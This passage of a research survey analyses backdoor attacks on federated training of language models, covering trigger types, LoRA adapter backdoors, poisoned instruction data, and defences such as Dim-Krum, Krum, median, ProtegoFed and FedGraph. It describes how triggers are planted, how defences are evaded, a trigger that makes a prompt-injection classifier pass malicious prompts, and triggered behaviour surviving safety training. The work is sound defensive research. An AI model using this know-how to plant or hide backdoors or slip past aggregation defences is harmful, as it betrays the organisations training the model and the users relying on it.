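Researchers could check this with a small experiment. They would train two copies of a next-word predictor, one with a table shared between input and output and one with separate tables, plant the same rare-word backdoor in both, and remove the attacker. They would then record the attack success rate and how far the trigger's row moves in each round, to see whether updates from the output side are large enough to matter. Repeating the experiment with and without Adam on the clients would show whether the optimizer makes the difference.

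## Do defences tested on images protect language models?

Some defences tested on images also protect language models, but only against certain triggers. In several text experiments, Krum and similar aggregation rules stopped backdoors triggered by a rare word but mostly failed when the trigger was an ordinary sentence. Norm clipping and weak noise did little against either kind of trigger. Researchers often say that text backdoors are harder to stop than image backdoors, based largely on a 2022 paper with a useful theory but a weak comparison with images.

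### When a malicious update looks normal

Krum and the clustering defences assume that a malicious update lies further from the honest updates than they lie from one another. Zhang, Su and Sun (2022), in *Dim-Krum*, worked out when this assumption fails. (They are a different group from the one behind Neurotoxin.)

They start with a single weight. Honest clients change it by $\mu$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The attacker's change has the same spread, but the backdoor shifts it by $\Delta$. The ratio $|\Delta|/\sigma$ is the relative backdoor strength. A defence that measures distance from $\mu$ makes a mistake when the malicious client happens to be closer to $\mu$ than an honest client is. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the probability of this is

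$$P_{\text{error}} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

To see why, measure everything in units of $\sigma$. The honest client deviates from $\mu$ by $\epsilon_1$ and the attacker by $\Delta/\sigma + \epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The attacker is closer when its squared deviation is smaller, which means that

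$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + \epsilon_2 - \epsilon_1\right)\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_1\right) < 0$$

This happens when exactly one of the two factors is negative. The factors are independent, and each has a mean of $\Delta/\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The formula includes a 2 because either factor can be the negative one.

If the shift is a tenth of the honest spread, the error probability is 2 × 0.528 × 0.472, or about 0.50, so the defence does no better than chance. If the shift is three times the spread, the probability falls to about 0.03.

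Krum, however, adds up squared differences over all the weights rather than just one, and this can hide even a strong backdoor. Suppose a model has a million weights with the same honest spread, and the backdoor shifts ten of them by $3\sigma$. An honest client's squared distance from the average is about 1,000,000 (in units of $\sigma^2$), and the attacker's is about 1,000,090. But honest clients' distances typically vary by about 1,400, so the extra 90 is too small to stand out. The attacker would be closer to the average than a given honest client about 48% of the time.

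If the defence compared only the ten affected weights, it would be comparing about 10 with about 100. Zhang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error for any set of weights. If the defence compares $k$ weights that all have the same relative strength $r$, the limit simplifies to

$$P_{\text{error}} < \frac{4\,(1 + r^2)}{k\,r^4}$$

With $k = 10$ and $r = 3$, this gives 40/810, or about 5%. These calculations treat the weights as independent, which they aren't in a real network, but the basic problem remains.

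### How Dim-Krum works

The server can't identify in advance which weights hold the backdoor, so Dim-Krum compares each pair of clients on the weights where those two differ most.

1. For each pair of clients, the server calculates the difference between their updates at every weight. It keeps the largest 0.1% of these differences, and their average is the distance between the two clients.
2. For each client, the server adds up the distances to its five nearest neighbours. It then adds 90% of the client's score from the previous round.
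3. The server finds the client with the lowest score and averages its update with those of its five neighbours.
4. Except in the last round, the server adds random noise to the result. For each weight, the noise has a standard deviation five times the spread among the chosen updates.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network, a type more common in image recognition. It classified texts by sliding filters over their word embeddings. The texts were film reviews from two datasets, Amazon product reviews, and news items in four categories. Ten clients, one of them malicious, trained the network on similar data for 30 rounds.

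The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the four datasets. The first attack changes only the embedding of a rare word, as Yoo and Kwak's does. The second trains the whole model on texts containing such a word. The sentence trigger is "I watched this 3d movie", and the last attack is HiddenKiller. The paper gives a single figure for Krum, Multi-Krum and a related rule called Bulyan.

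| Trigger | FedAvg | Median | Krum | Dim-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, embedding only | 99.40% | 80.73% | 11.49% | 13.22% |
| Rare word, whole model | 99.17% | 87.78% | 64.20% | 15.29% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 99.85% | 97.45% | 22.16% |
| Sentence structure | 78.83% | 60.10% | 41.64% | 22.90% |
| Average | 94.35% | 82.12% | 53.69% | 18.39% |

Dim-Krum lowered average clean accuracy by about two percentage points compared with FedAvg. Its remaining ASR of 18.39% overstates how much of the backdoor survived, because some of the counted successes are probably ordinary mistakes. On Amazon reviews, the protected model got 11.42% of normal reviews wrong, almost the same as the ASR of 11.44%. On news, it got 9.94% wrong, which would be about 3.3% for each of the three wrong categories if the mistakes were spread evenly, close to the ASR of 3.19%. The backdoor seems to have disappeared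 completely on both datasets. On the shorter film reviews, the ASR was 32.65%, compared with an error rate of 21.91%, so some of the backdoor probably survived.

The theory explains only part of this success. As it predicts, the ASR for the sentence trigger went back up to 99.91% when the defence compared all the weights instead of the top 0.1%. But the ASR also rose to 64.17% without the noise and to 52.86% without the scores from earlier rounds, so the defence needed both of these as well as the right choice of weights.

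Those earlier scores would be hard to use on phones, because they help only if the same clients take part repeatedly, as a small group of hospitals might. A phone that takes part once in 10,000 rounds has no recent score, and secure aggregation would hide its update from the server anyway.

A bigger weakness is non-IID data. When Zhang and colleagues divided the texts unevenly, using a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.9$, Dim-Krum's ASR rose to 57.25%, compared with 69.61% for Krum. Its clean accuracy was also seven points below FedAvg's. The higher ASR fits the theory, because clients with different data send more varied updates, which increases $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ doubles, a relative strength of 3 becomes 1.5, and the single-weight error rises from 3% to 25%. Real users' data are non-IID, so 57% is probably a better estimate of the ASR in practice than 18%.

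Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it and so kept their changes small. The ASR stayed between 13% and 18%. But these attackers used only rare words as triggers, not the inserted sentence, which was the hardest trigger for the other defences to stop.

### Are text backdoors harder to stop than image backdoors?

The evidence that defences tested on images also protect language models is much weaker than published claims suggest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they do, and explain this by the lower relative strength of text attacks. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, repeats both the claim and the explanation.

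Zhang and colleagues rely on the comparison described earlier, with ASRs below 75% on images and above 95% on text. The image figure comes from Wan and Chen's *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (2021). But according to Zhang and colleagues, the ASR on images was also below 75% with FedAvg, which has no defence. The image attack was therefore weaker even without a defence, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the defences work.

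An attacker also took part in every round of the Dim-Krum experiment, but in at most about one round in ten in Yoo and Kwak's main experiments. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite Yoo and Kwak as further evidence of what one malicious client in ten can do to a language model.

Zhang and colleagues directly compared how far the malicious client stood out on images and on text. Its distance score was far above the median client's on images but below it on text, where the attacker looked more normal than a typical honest client. However, the image test used only MNIST digits and a small network called LeNet. Honest clients probably agree closely on a task as easy as recognising digits, and close agreement makes any attacker stand out.

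They also assumed that $\sigma$ was the same for every weight, because estimates for individual weights were unstable and an attacker could distort them. But using a single $\sigma$ removes one of the main differences between text and images. Honest clients hardly change the embedding of a rare word, so $\sigma$ is close to zero for those weights and the relative strength of an attack on them is huge.

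Image results aren't a reliable baseline for judging text results either, because some of them partly reflect programming errors. *BackFed* found that the published code for an image attack called A3FL let triggered pixels range from −2 to 2, when valid values lie between 0 and 1. Correcting this made the attack much less effective. *BackFed* also found a mistake in the code for another attack, 3DFed, that made one defence much worse at detecting malicious updates.

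The evidence suggests only that text classifiers in one set-up were very hard to protect with existing rules. Researchers would need to test text and image classifiers against equally strong attacks and equally frequent attackers to find out whether text classifiers are harder to protect.

### Why the median can stop a rare word

Yoo and Kwak tested several defences against their rare-word attack on DistilBERT. Checking each client's accuracy didn't help, because models with the backdoor were as accurate as those without it.

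Norm clipping barely helped either. The lowest limit that didn't harm clean accuracy was 0.5. With that limit, the attack progressed more slowly but ended at almost the same success rate. Lower limits weakened the backdoor but also made the model less accurate.

Clipping is a poor fit for this attack because changing the trigger word's embedding adds little to the length of the update. The lengths of changes to different weights combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. If normal training produces a change of length 0.4 and the attacker adds a change of length 0.3 to the trigger word's embedding, the whole update has a length of only $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$, so the server wouldn't clip it. Clipping did work against ordinary data poisoning, which changed the whole model and produced much longer updates.

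Weak noise was even less effective. The largest standard deviation that left clean accuracy intact was 0.0005. At 0.001, the noise noticeably damaged the model, but the attack success rate was still about 75%.

The noise fails because it spreads over the whole model while the backdoor sits in one row of the embedding table. A DistilBERT embedding has 768 numbers, so noise of 0.0005 per number shifts the row by a length of about 0.014. The attacker's change of 0.3 still shifts the row by 0.03 after averaging over ten clients, all in the direction the attacker wants. Over the model's 66 million weights, the same noise has a length of about 4. Increasing the noise would therefore disturb the rest of the model long before it erased the backdoor.

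In his bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating differential privacy on language processing federated learning*, Van Opstal (2024) tested noise on a model that sorted non-IID news items into four categories. His first "weak" noise setting gave an accuracy of 25%, because the model put every item in the same category. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.5, which is 3,000 times the highest setting that Yoo and Kwak found harmless. The models and set-ups differ, but the result is a good reason to choose the noise level separately for each task.

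The coordinate-wise median works much better against attacks that use rare words as triggers. Honest clients leave the trigger's embedding almost unchanged, so the median change stays near zero however large the attacker's update is. Attackers can get around this only if they make up at least half of the clients in a round.

Yoo and Kwak found that the median's protection weakened noticeably only when 20% of clients were malicious, which is roughly what we would expect. When 20 of 100 clients are attackers and ten clients are selected at random each round, at least half of those selected are attackers in about one round in 40. That would happen about once in the 50 rounds of training on newsgroup posts. With ten attackers, it would happen in about one round in 1,500.

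Multi-Krum also prevented the backdoor when fewer than 10% of clients were malicious, but it lowered clean accuracy by about seven percentage points. The median's main drawback was the slower aggregation described earlier.

An ordinary sentence used as a trigger poses a different problem for the median because honest clients also change the weights involved. Suppose nine honest clients send updates to one weight of −0.4, −0.3 and so on up to 0.4, so the median is zero. If an attacker sends +10, the median of all ten updates is 0.05. That is far less than the mean of 1, but it still moves the weight slightly in the attacker's chosen direction, and this happens at many weights in every round. In the Dim-Krum experiment, the sentence attack still had an ASR of 99.85% when the median was used.

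The type of trigger therefore explains most of the apparent conflict between the two papers. Zhang and colleagues found existing defences weak mainly because they included sentence triggers and attacks that change the whole model. Krum also worked well in their tests against the embedding attack, the one closest to Yoo and Kwak's, cutting the ASR to 11.49% in the convolutional network and 11.35% in a recurrent one. Their table gives 53.69% for a second recurrent network, but this looks like a copying error because it exactly matches the overall average from the main experiment. The other figures in the table imply about 12%.

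The results for the median still conflict. In the Dim-Krum experiment, the embedding attack succeeded 80.73% of the time against the median. If honest clients never used the trigger word, the median of their updates to its embedding would be zero and the attack should have failed completely.

Zhang and colleagues' vocabulary may explain this. They kept 25,000 words and replaced all others with a single "unknown" token. If the trigger wasn't among the 25,000, the attacker was changing the embedding of the unknown token, which honest clients also train. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by repeating the test with a trigger word that is in the vocabulary but not in the honest clients' texts.

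### Newer tests on transformers

The Dim-Krum experiments didn't include a transformer. *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared four defences on two transformers: BERT, which classified film reviews, and GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights and predicted the next word in Shakespeare. The server selected ten of 100 clients per round, and attackers were active from round 10 to round 30.

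The following results are for GPT-2 with 10% malicious clients.

| Defence | Rare-word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 94% within 12 rounds | 68% within 10 rounds |
| Multi-Krum | 0% | 70% in under 10 rounds |
| FLAME | 0% | 70% in under 10 rounds |

Weak noise also failed against rare words: the attack success rate (ASR) reached 90% within 17 rounds. The sentence triggers contained profanity and hate speech, and the attackers planted them with Neurotoxin. One of the rare-word attacks also used Neurotoxin but failed against Multi-Krum and FLAME, so the trigger made the difference, not the method of planting it. This is the best evidence that the type of trigger matters, because the model, data and defences were the same in both cases.

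On BERT, Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the attack success rate (ASR) of two fixed-trigger attacks below 10%. Kim and colleagues also tried triggers written by a language model, which paraphrased each review in its own style. Under norm clipping and weak noise, this attack's average ASR was 61%. They count it as successful only above 50%, because a model guessing between two labels would reach 50% by chance.

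The 50% threshold is questionable because a trained classifier does better than chance. If a clean BERT model misclassifies 10% of negative reviews, its attack success rate on them would already be about 10%, and an attack that raised the rate to 45% would be working fairly well. Kim and colleagues report that Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the paraphrase attack's success rate below 50%, but that doesn't show that these defences stopped it.

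Choe and colleagues tested phrases of ordinary words on an LSTM trained on Reddit data in 2025. In each of 100 rounds, one of the ten clients was malicious. The table shows how many rounds passed before the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 3%.

| Defence | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 166 |
| Norm clipping | 166 | 218 |
| Weak noise | 133 | 218 |
| Multi-Krum | 103 | 166 |
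| FLAME | 78 | 162 |
| Weak noise and Multi-Krum | 78 | 162 |
| Norm clipping and Multi-Krum | 0 | 47 |

Norm clipping on its own made both backdoors last longer than they did with no defence. One possible reason is that clipping also shrank updates from honest clients that would otherwise have overwritten the backdoor. Another is that the SDBA attacker scaled its update to exactly the permitted length, which could have made it larger than it would have been without clipping.

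Combining norm clipping with Multi-Krum worked much better than either alone. It stopped Neurotoxin entirely and cut how long SDBA lasted from 166 rounds to 47. The combination is worth testing on transformers, especially since Kim and colleagues also suggest following Multi-Krum with a second step that needs little computation.

Both 2025 papers found that Multi-Krum and FLAME fail against trigger phrases or sentences, but the papers share a corresponding author, so their findings aren't fully independent. Neither comparison includes Dim-Krum or the median. Kim and colleagues judged the defences by attack success rate, so their results don't show whether Multi-Krum reduces a transformer's accuracy as much as Yoo and Kwak found.

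### How much computation do the better defences need?

Kim and colleagues measured how long defences took to combine the updates for GPT-2 Medium. Norm clipping and weak noise took about 4 seconds per round, Multi-Krum took 27 and FLAME took 63. These times suggest that Choe and colleagues could have included Multi-Krum and FLAME in their GPT-2 tests, which used a model about a third the size of GPT-2 Medium.

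Kim and colleagues expect this extra computing time to grow exponentially in models with billions of weights, but the time to compare two updates should grow only in proportion to their length. A model with seven billion weights would need about 20 times as long as GPT-2 Medium, or nine minutes per round, which is slow but possible if the server has enough memory.

The number of clients is a bigger problem. Multi-Krum compares every pair of clients, and going from 10 clients to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, so each round would take about 50 minutes for GPT-2 Medium. The median doesn't compare pairs, but it has to find the middle value separately for every weight.

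### Defences that need pixels or a few classes

Norm clipping, Krum and the median treat an update as a list of numbers, so they can run on any model. Other defences rely on properties of images or on a small set of possible outputs.

Neural Cleanse, the defence for centrally trained models mentioned earlier, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any image. Using the earlier notation for a patch, with mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ (here a pattern of pixels, not a shift in an update), it minimises

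$$L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\,\tau\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

over many images $x$. The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the label $\tau$, and the second is small when the patch is small. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If nine labels need large patches and the tenth needs only a few pixels, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

This runs into several problems with next-word prediction:

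- The search has to be repeated for every possible output. At one minute each, ten labels take ten minutes, but 50,000 words take almost 35 days.
- The method adjusts pixels gradually. A word can't change gradually into another word, and a search over embeddings may end at a set of numbers that belongs to no word. Trying every combination instead would mean testing 125 trillion three-word triggers.
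- A short trigger isn't suspicious in a language model. A good keyboard should suggest "Angeles" after "Los" almost every time, so a search for short phrases that force a particular word would find thousands of harmless ones.

Sentiment classifiers avoid the first and third problems because they have only two or three labels, but the second remains.

The survey *Federated Large Language Models* describes a defence called AGSD, which looks for models that are biased or overconfident in their predictions, then uses clustering and each client's past behaviour to decide whose updates to trust. The survey notes that an attack designed to keep the model's confidence low might get past AGSD. Overconfidence is also harder to interpret in word prediction than in image classification, because a language model should be nearly certain of "Angeles" after "Los" but very unsure of the next word after "I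 went to the".

Some recent defences are tied even more closely to images. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes CLIP-Fed, which cleans the shared model using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The server builds a dataset without any client's data, partly through frequency analysis, which separates an image's fine detail from its broad shapes. CLIP-Fed also corrects the distortions that the backdoor causes in each class's "prototype", the typical internal representation of its members.

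A version for text would need a replacement for nearly every part. A trusted language model could perhaps replace CLIP, but a sequence of tokens has no fine detail for frequency analysis to separate. Prototypes could work for film reviews, because all the positive ones have something in common. In word prediction, the class "the" would contain every context in which "the" comes next, so the server would learn very little from a single prototype.

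## What changes when clients fine-tune a large language model?

When clients fine-tune a large language model together, they usually freeze it and train only small matrices added to it. Freezing the model protects the embeddings of rare words, where a backdoor can last longest, but backdoors still work well in the added matrices. The threat may also come from outside the group of clients, since honest clients can unknowingly collect poisoned data and the pretrained model can already contain a backdoor.

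### One round of federated instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of instructions and good answers. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) describe the usual federated version in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*.

1. The server sends every client the same pretrained model and a set of small added matrices, called an adapter.
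2. Each client trains the adapter on its own instructions and answers, and leaves the pretrained weights as they are.
3. The clients send back only their adapters. The server combines them and sends out the result.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, often for 20 to 100 rounds.

With LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, the model replaces a frozen matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ has only $r$ columns, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. The factor $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor (not the $\alpha$ of the Dirichlet distribution). Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect at first.

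If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 4 contain 32,768 in total. In the FedGraph experiments, Chen and colleagues used rank 32 and trained about 16.8 million weights, or 0.25% of the model's 6.7 billion.

Defences also need less computation when adapters are small. Multi-Krum, estimated earlier to take nine minutes per round on a full seven-billion-weight model, would take just over a second on adapters of this size.

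The clients are usually organisations rather than phones, and most experiments have between 10 and 25 of them. Often every client takes part in every round, so an attacker never has to wait to be selected, and honest clients never get a long run of rounds without the attacker in which to overwrite the backdoor.

Most of the experiments below use models with seven or eight billion weights. The most common is Llama 2, which came out in 2023. Today's frontier models are far more capable and have had much more safety training, but their developers mostly keep the weights private, so outside organisations couldn't fine-tune them this way. A few hospitals could realistically train an open model of the size used in these experiments, so the results are more relevant to them than to a frontier developer.

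### Where can the backdoor go?

Yoo and Kwak's rare-word attack changed only the trigger word's embedding. This attack is impossible when the embeddings are frozen, because the attacker can send the server only an adapter.

Rare words still make good triggers. The frozen model gives "cf" a distinctive embedding, and the adapter can learn to respond to it. Zhao and colleagues used "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq" as triggers and got attack success rates of 93% to 98%. The ordinary word "Firstly" did just as well, at 94% to over 99%, as we would expect if a rare embedding no longer gives the attacker an advantage.

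*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) showed that such a backdoor needs little data, though the experiments did not use federated learning. Lelle trained adapters for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 normal ones was enough to make the model classify malicious prompts as harmless whenever they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 96%. A version with seven billion weights needed about 15 poisoned examples.

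The ASR depended on the adapter's rank. With 25 poisoned examples, it was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A small adapter may therefore have less capacity for a backdoor, but a low rank isn't a dependable defence. Zhao and colleagues used rank 4 in all their attacks, though with larger models and more poisoned data. Lelle's paper is a single-author preprint about one classification task, so the exact numbers may not carry over to open-ended text.

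Lelle also looked for the backdoor inside the model. Replacing the internal signals in the middle and later feed-forward layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%, which fits Choe and colleagues' finding that feed-forward layers were the best place for a backdoor in GPT-2. But attention layers alone can apparently hold a backdoor too. Chen and colleagues' attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time, and they trained exactly as many weights as adapters on two attention matrices in each of Llama 2's 32 layers would contain, which suggests that they trained only attention layers.

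Every word in every client's text passes through the same adapter matrices, $A$ and $B$, so honest clients keep changing both as they train, whereas a rare word's embedding row can go unused. This suggests that a backdoor should fade faster in an adapter than in a rare word's embedding. The main experiments don't test this, because the attacker or the poisoned data stays until the end of training.

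### Why averaging the two matrices causes problems

Servers often average the clients' $A$ matrices and $B$ matrices separately, which isn't the same as averaging the changes the clients made to the model. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client has $A = 2$ and $B = 1$, with a product of 2. Another has $A = 0$ and $B = 3$, with a product of 0. The mean of the products is 1. But the server averages the $A$ values to 1 and the $B$ values to 2, so it gets a product of 2, twice as large as it should be.

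*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the reason, which is that multiplying the two averages combines every client's $B$ with every client's $A$. With ten clients, the result contains 100 products, and 90 of them mix matrices from two different clients. If $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the averages over $m$ clients, the error works out as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} B_iA_i - \bar{B}\bar{A} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(B_i - \bar{B})(A_i - \bar{A})$$

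In the example, the right-hand side is $\frac{(-1)(1) + (1)(-1)}{2} = -1$, which is the difference between 1 and 2. The error disappears if all clients have the same $A$ or the same $B$, and it stays small if their matrices are similar. Since all clients start each round from the same adapter, the error in one round is usually smaller than in this example. However, *CFLoRA* (2026) warns that the error compounds over many rounds and makes training converge less well.

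The server can average the products instead, but the result may not fit into an adapter of the same size. The average of ten products of rank 4 can have a rank of up to 40. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) compressed the average back to the original rank and kept about 95% of it, as measured by its singular values (the strengths of its separate components).

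*FedEx-LoRA* (2024) makes aggregation exact by having the server average $A$ and $B$ separately and add the leftover error to the "frozen" weights. If that error contains part of a malicious update, that part would end up in weights the clients no longer train, and they could counteract it only through their adapters. This risk is an inference from the method, and no experiment has shown it.

A server that inspects each matrix alone can also misjudge the clients. A client with $A = 2$ and $B = 1$ looks different from one with $A = 1$ and $B = 2$, although the product is 2 in both cases and changes the model in the same way. Overlooking a harmful update is more dangerous, and Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that checking the two matrices separately can miss a harmful product.

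Comparing the products takes little extra work. The server can calculate the similarity of two clients' products without ever writing out the large matrices:

$$\langle B_1A_1,\, B_2A_2\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\!\big((B_1^{\top}B_2)(A_2A_1^{\top})\big)$$

With a rank of 4, both brackets on the right are 4 × 4 matrices, and "tr" adds up the diagonal of their product. The same formula gives the length of each client's product and the distance between any two. If the server still averages $A$ and $B$ separately, it should also test the combined adapter, because most of the products in it pair one client's $B$ with another's $A$.

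### When the target is a behaviour

A model that generates text can learn a harmful behaviour rather than a single wrong label. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) is the main early study. Its malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, but the same set-up could produce one.

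Ten clients, three of them malicious, fine-tuned Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and the server selected three clients in each of 100 rounds. The honest clients trained on real chatbot conversations, while the malicious clients used examples written by another language model. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge model classified as safe.

| Training | Safe answers |
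|---|---|
| No attack | 66% |
| Attack, plain averaging | 11% |
| Attack, median | 14% |
| Attack, Krum | 17% |
| Attack, then extra safety training | 83% |

The attack reduced safety only from 83% to 43% when measured with a simpler test that looks for refusal phrases, another example of how much results depend on the way open text is scored.

Ye and colleagues write that existing defences improved safety by at most four percentage points. Their results include larger gains, such as 5.4 points for Krum in this table (before rounding) and 15 points for another defence on the phrase test with other data, but none of the existing defences came close to undoing the damage.

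They think these defences fail because honest and malicious clients learn much the same thing, namely to answer a request directly and in detail. When they compared the clients' updates, those from malicious clients didn't form a separate group.

The extra safety training worked much better. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the combined model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which paired normal requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe answers. The server doesn't need to identify any attacker to do this. But it may work only because the harmful behaviour appears without a trigger, so ordinary examples can train against it. If the model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, the server won't know which phrase to include in the examples. Lelle cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that behaviour tied to a trigger can survive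 standard safety training.

### Poisoned data spread over honest clients

Zhao, Hu and Liu studied an attacker who isn't a client and who puts poisoned examples into public datasets, crowdsourced work or conversations with a chatbot. Honest organisations later collect these examples as training data. In the experiments, the poisoned answers ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link.

Averaging dilutes a single malicious update, but not this attack. In the earlier example, averaging cut one attacker's change of +1.00 to +0.10. If all ten clients have a few poisoned examples, and each client's examples together move the weight by +0.10, the average is also +0.10 and no client's update looks unusual.

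The researchers measure this effect with a ratio. If $\Delta$ is the combined update and $\Delta_{\text{b}}$ is the part of it that points in the backdoor's direction, then

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{b}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \Delta_{\text{b}} \rVert^2}$$

The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) is the squared length of the backdoor part divided by the squared length of the rest. If the lengths are 3 and 4, the ratio is 9/16, or 0.56. In the experiments it rose quickly, peaked and then declined, because a model that has already learned the backdoor has little more to learn from the poisoned examples. A low ratio late in training therefore does not show that the model is safe. A server also cannot use the ratio to detect an attack, because estimating the backdoor's direction requires knowing which clients have poisoned data.

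Ten honest clients trained adapters for the seven-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 or Vicuna, a chatbot built on an earlier Llama model. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the attack success rate was 93% or more on both models and both sets of questions. It was still above 70% when only 2% of each client's data was poisoned. When only some of the ten clients had poisoned data, at 10% each, the rate was below 1% with one such client and above 60% with four.

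Zhao and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Two of the three defences they tested, Krum and FreqFed (which clusters clients by the low-frequency part of their updates), kept the ASR close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. All three failed once most clients had poisoned data, as expected of methods that rely on a clean majority. The clients in these tests had similar data, so Krum and FreqFed might fail at a lower proportion of poisoned clients with real organisations' data.

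### Can honest clients clean their own data?

If most clients have some poisoned examples, removing whole clients doesn't make sense. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposed removing the poisoned examples instead. The method runs once, before training starts.

1. For every training example, the client calculates how that example would change the $B$ matrix in the model's last layer. It then breaks this change down into frequencies, much as image compression does with a picture.
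2. The client groups similar examples and sends the server the centre of its largest group.
3. The server groups these centres, calculates the centre of the main group and sends it to all clients.
4. Each client adds this shared centre to its own examples and groups them again. It keeps the group that contains the shared centre and deletes the rest.

The third step helps clients whose own data is mostly poisoned, since their largest group would otherwise be the wrong one. It also makes up for small local datasets. An existing filter designed for centralised training missed about half of the poisoned examples on a Llama model when ten clients each used it.

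The main experiment had 25 honest clients, each with 10% poisoned data, and tested four kinds of trigger on each of four sets of questions. Robust aggregation mostly failed. Krum, for example, left the ASR above 70% in 13 of the 16 combinations, and in two of the other three the attack was fairly weak even without a defence. On one set of questions, ONION, the filter that deletes suspicious words, removed so many important words that clean accuracy fell from 46% to 10%, while the ASR for rare-word triggers stayed at 95%.

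ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 cases, with little effect on clean accuracy. It also deleted some clean examples. In the worst case, the reported scores imply that these made up about a quarter of the deleted examples.

This result is promising, but a malicious client would skip the filter, so the server would still need a defence against harmful updates. The two studies of poisoned data at honest clients share three authors, and both are preprints. *ProtegoFed* does include models of sizes other than the usual seven billion weights, from one billion (Llama 3.2) to 70 billion (Llama 2).

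### Can the server look for clients that agree too much?

Chen and colleagues returned to malicious clients in their workshop paper on FedGraph. They start from the idea that attackers with a shared goal send unusually similar updates, whereas honest clients with different data send varied ones.

1. It calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
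2. It draws a network of clients and links any two whose similarity is above 0.8.
3. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest.
4. It looks for a group of clients with similar numbers that makes up more than half of the total, and gives the others zero weight.

Ten clients took part in every round, and up to four were malicious. Each malicious client poisoned half of its data. In one task, the trigger was meant to make the model insult the user. With plain averaging, the five attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 44% to 92% of the time, and FedGraph reduced all five success rates to zero. It detected 95.5% of malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME never detected more than a third of the malicious updates in this task and rejected at least 40% of the honest ones.

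FedGraph took little extra time. With 50 clients, it combined the adapters in 0.75 seconds per round instead of 0.11, and the whole round took about 20% longer.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret. The paper's summary gives attack success rates below 10%, but when the target was a wrong sentiment label, the rate under FedGraph was still between 29% and 50%. The backdoor may have disappeared anyway, because the model gave the target label about as often without the trigger. That label may have been correct for some of the test reviews.

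The attacks meant to make the model answer harmful requests also worked about as well without the trigger as with it. On Llama 2 with plain averaging, for example, a rare-word attack succeeded 48% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it. These attacks seem to have weakened the model's safety in general, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, instead of planting a backdoor.

The text quality scores suggest something went wrong in the training or the scoring. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 255,749 for plain averaging and 353 for FedGraph. A model that picked at random from Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000, so by this measure plain averaging did worse than random guessing.

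The evidence on whether attackers resemble one another is mixed. Ye and colleagues found no such pattern, but their malicious clients used two different datasets and no trigger, while Chen and colleagues' attackers shared a goal and poisoned half of their data. Chen and colleagues also give an example in which the honest clients form the dense group instead. FedGraph can work in both situations because it only requires a majority of clients to have similar positions in the network. But if the honest clients have few links, a single attacker may look just like them. And if poisoned data has reached most clients, the majority that FedGraph relies on will include those clients.

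### What if there is no server?

Organisations can also fine-tune a model without a server, by exchanging adapters directly with a few partners. Each participant, called a node, averages the adapters it receives with its own. A backdoor can spread this way, because a node that absorbs part of it passes that part on in the next round.

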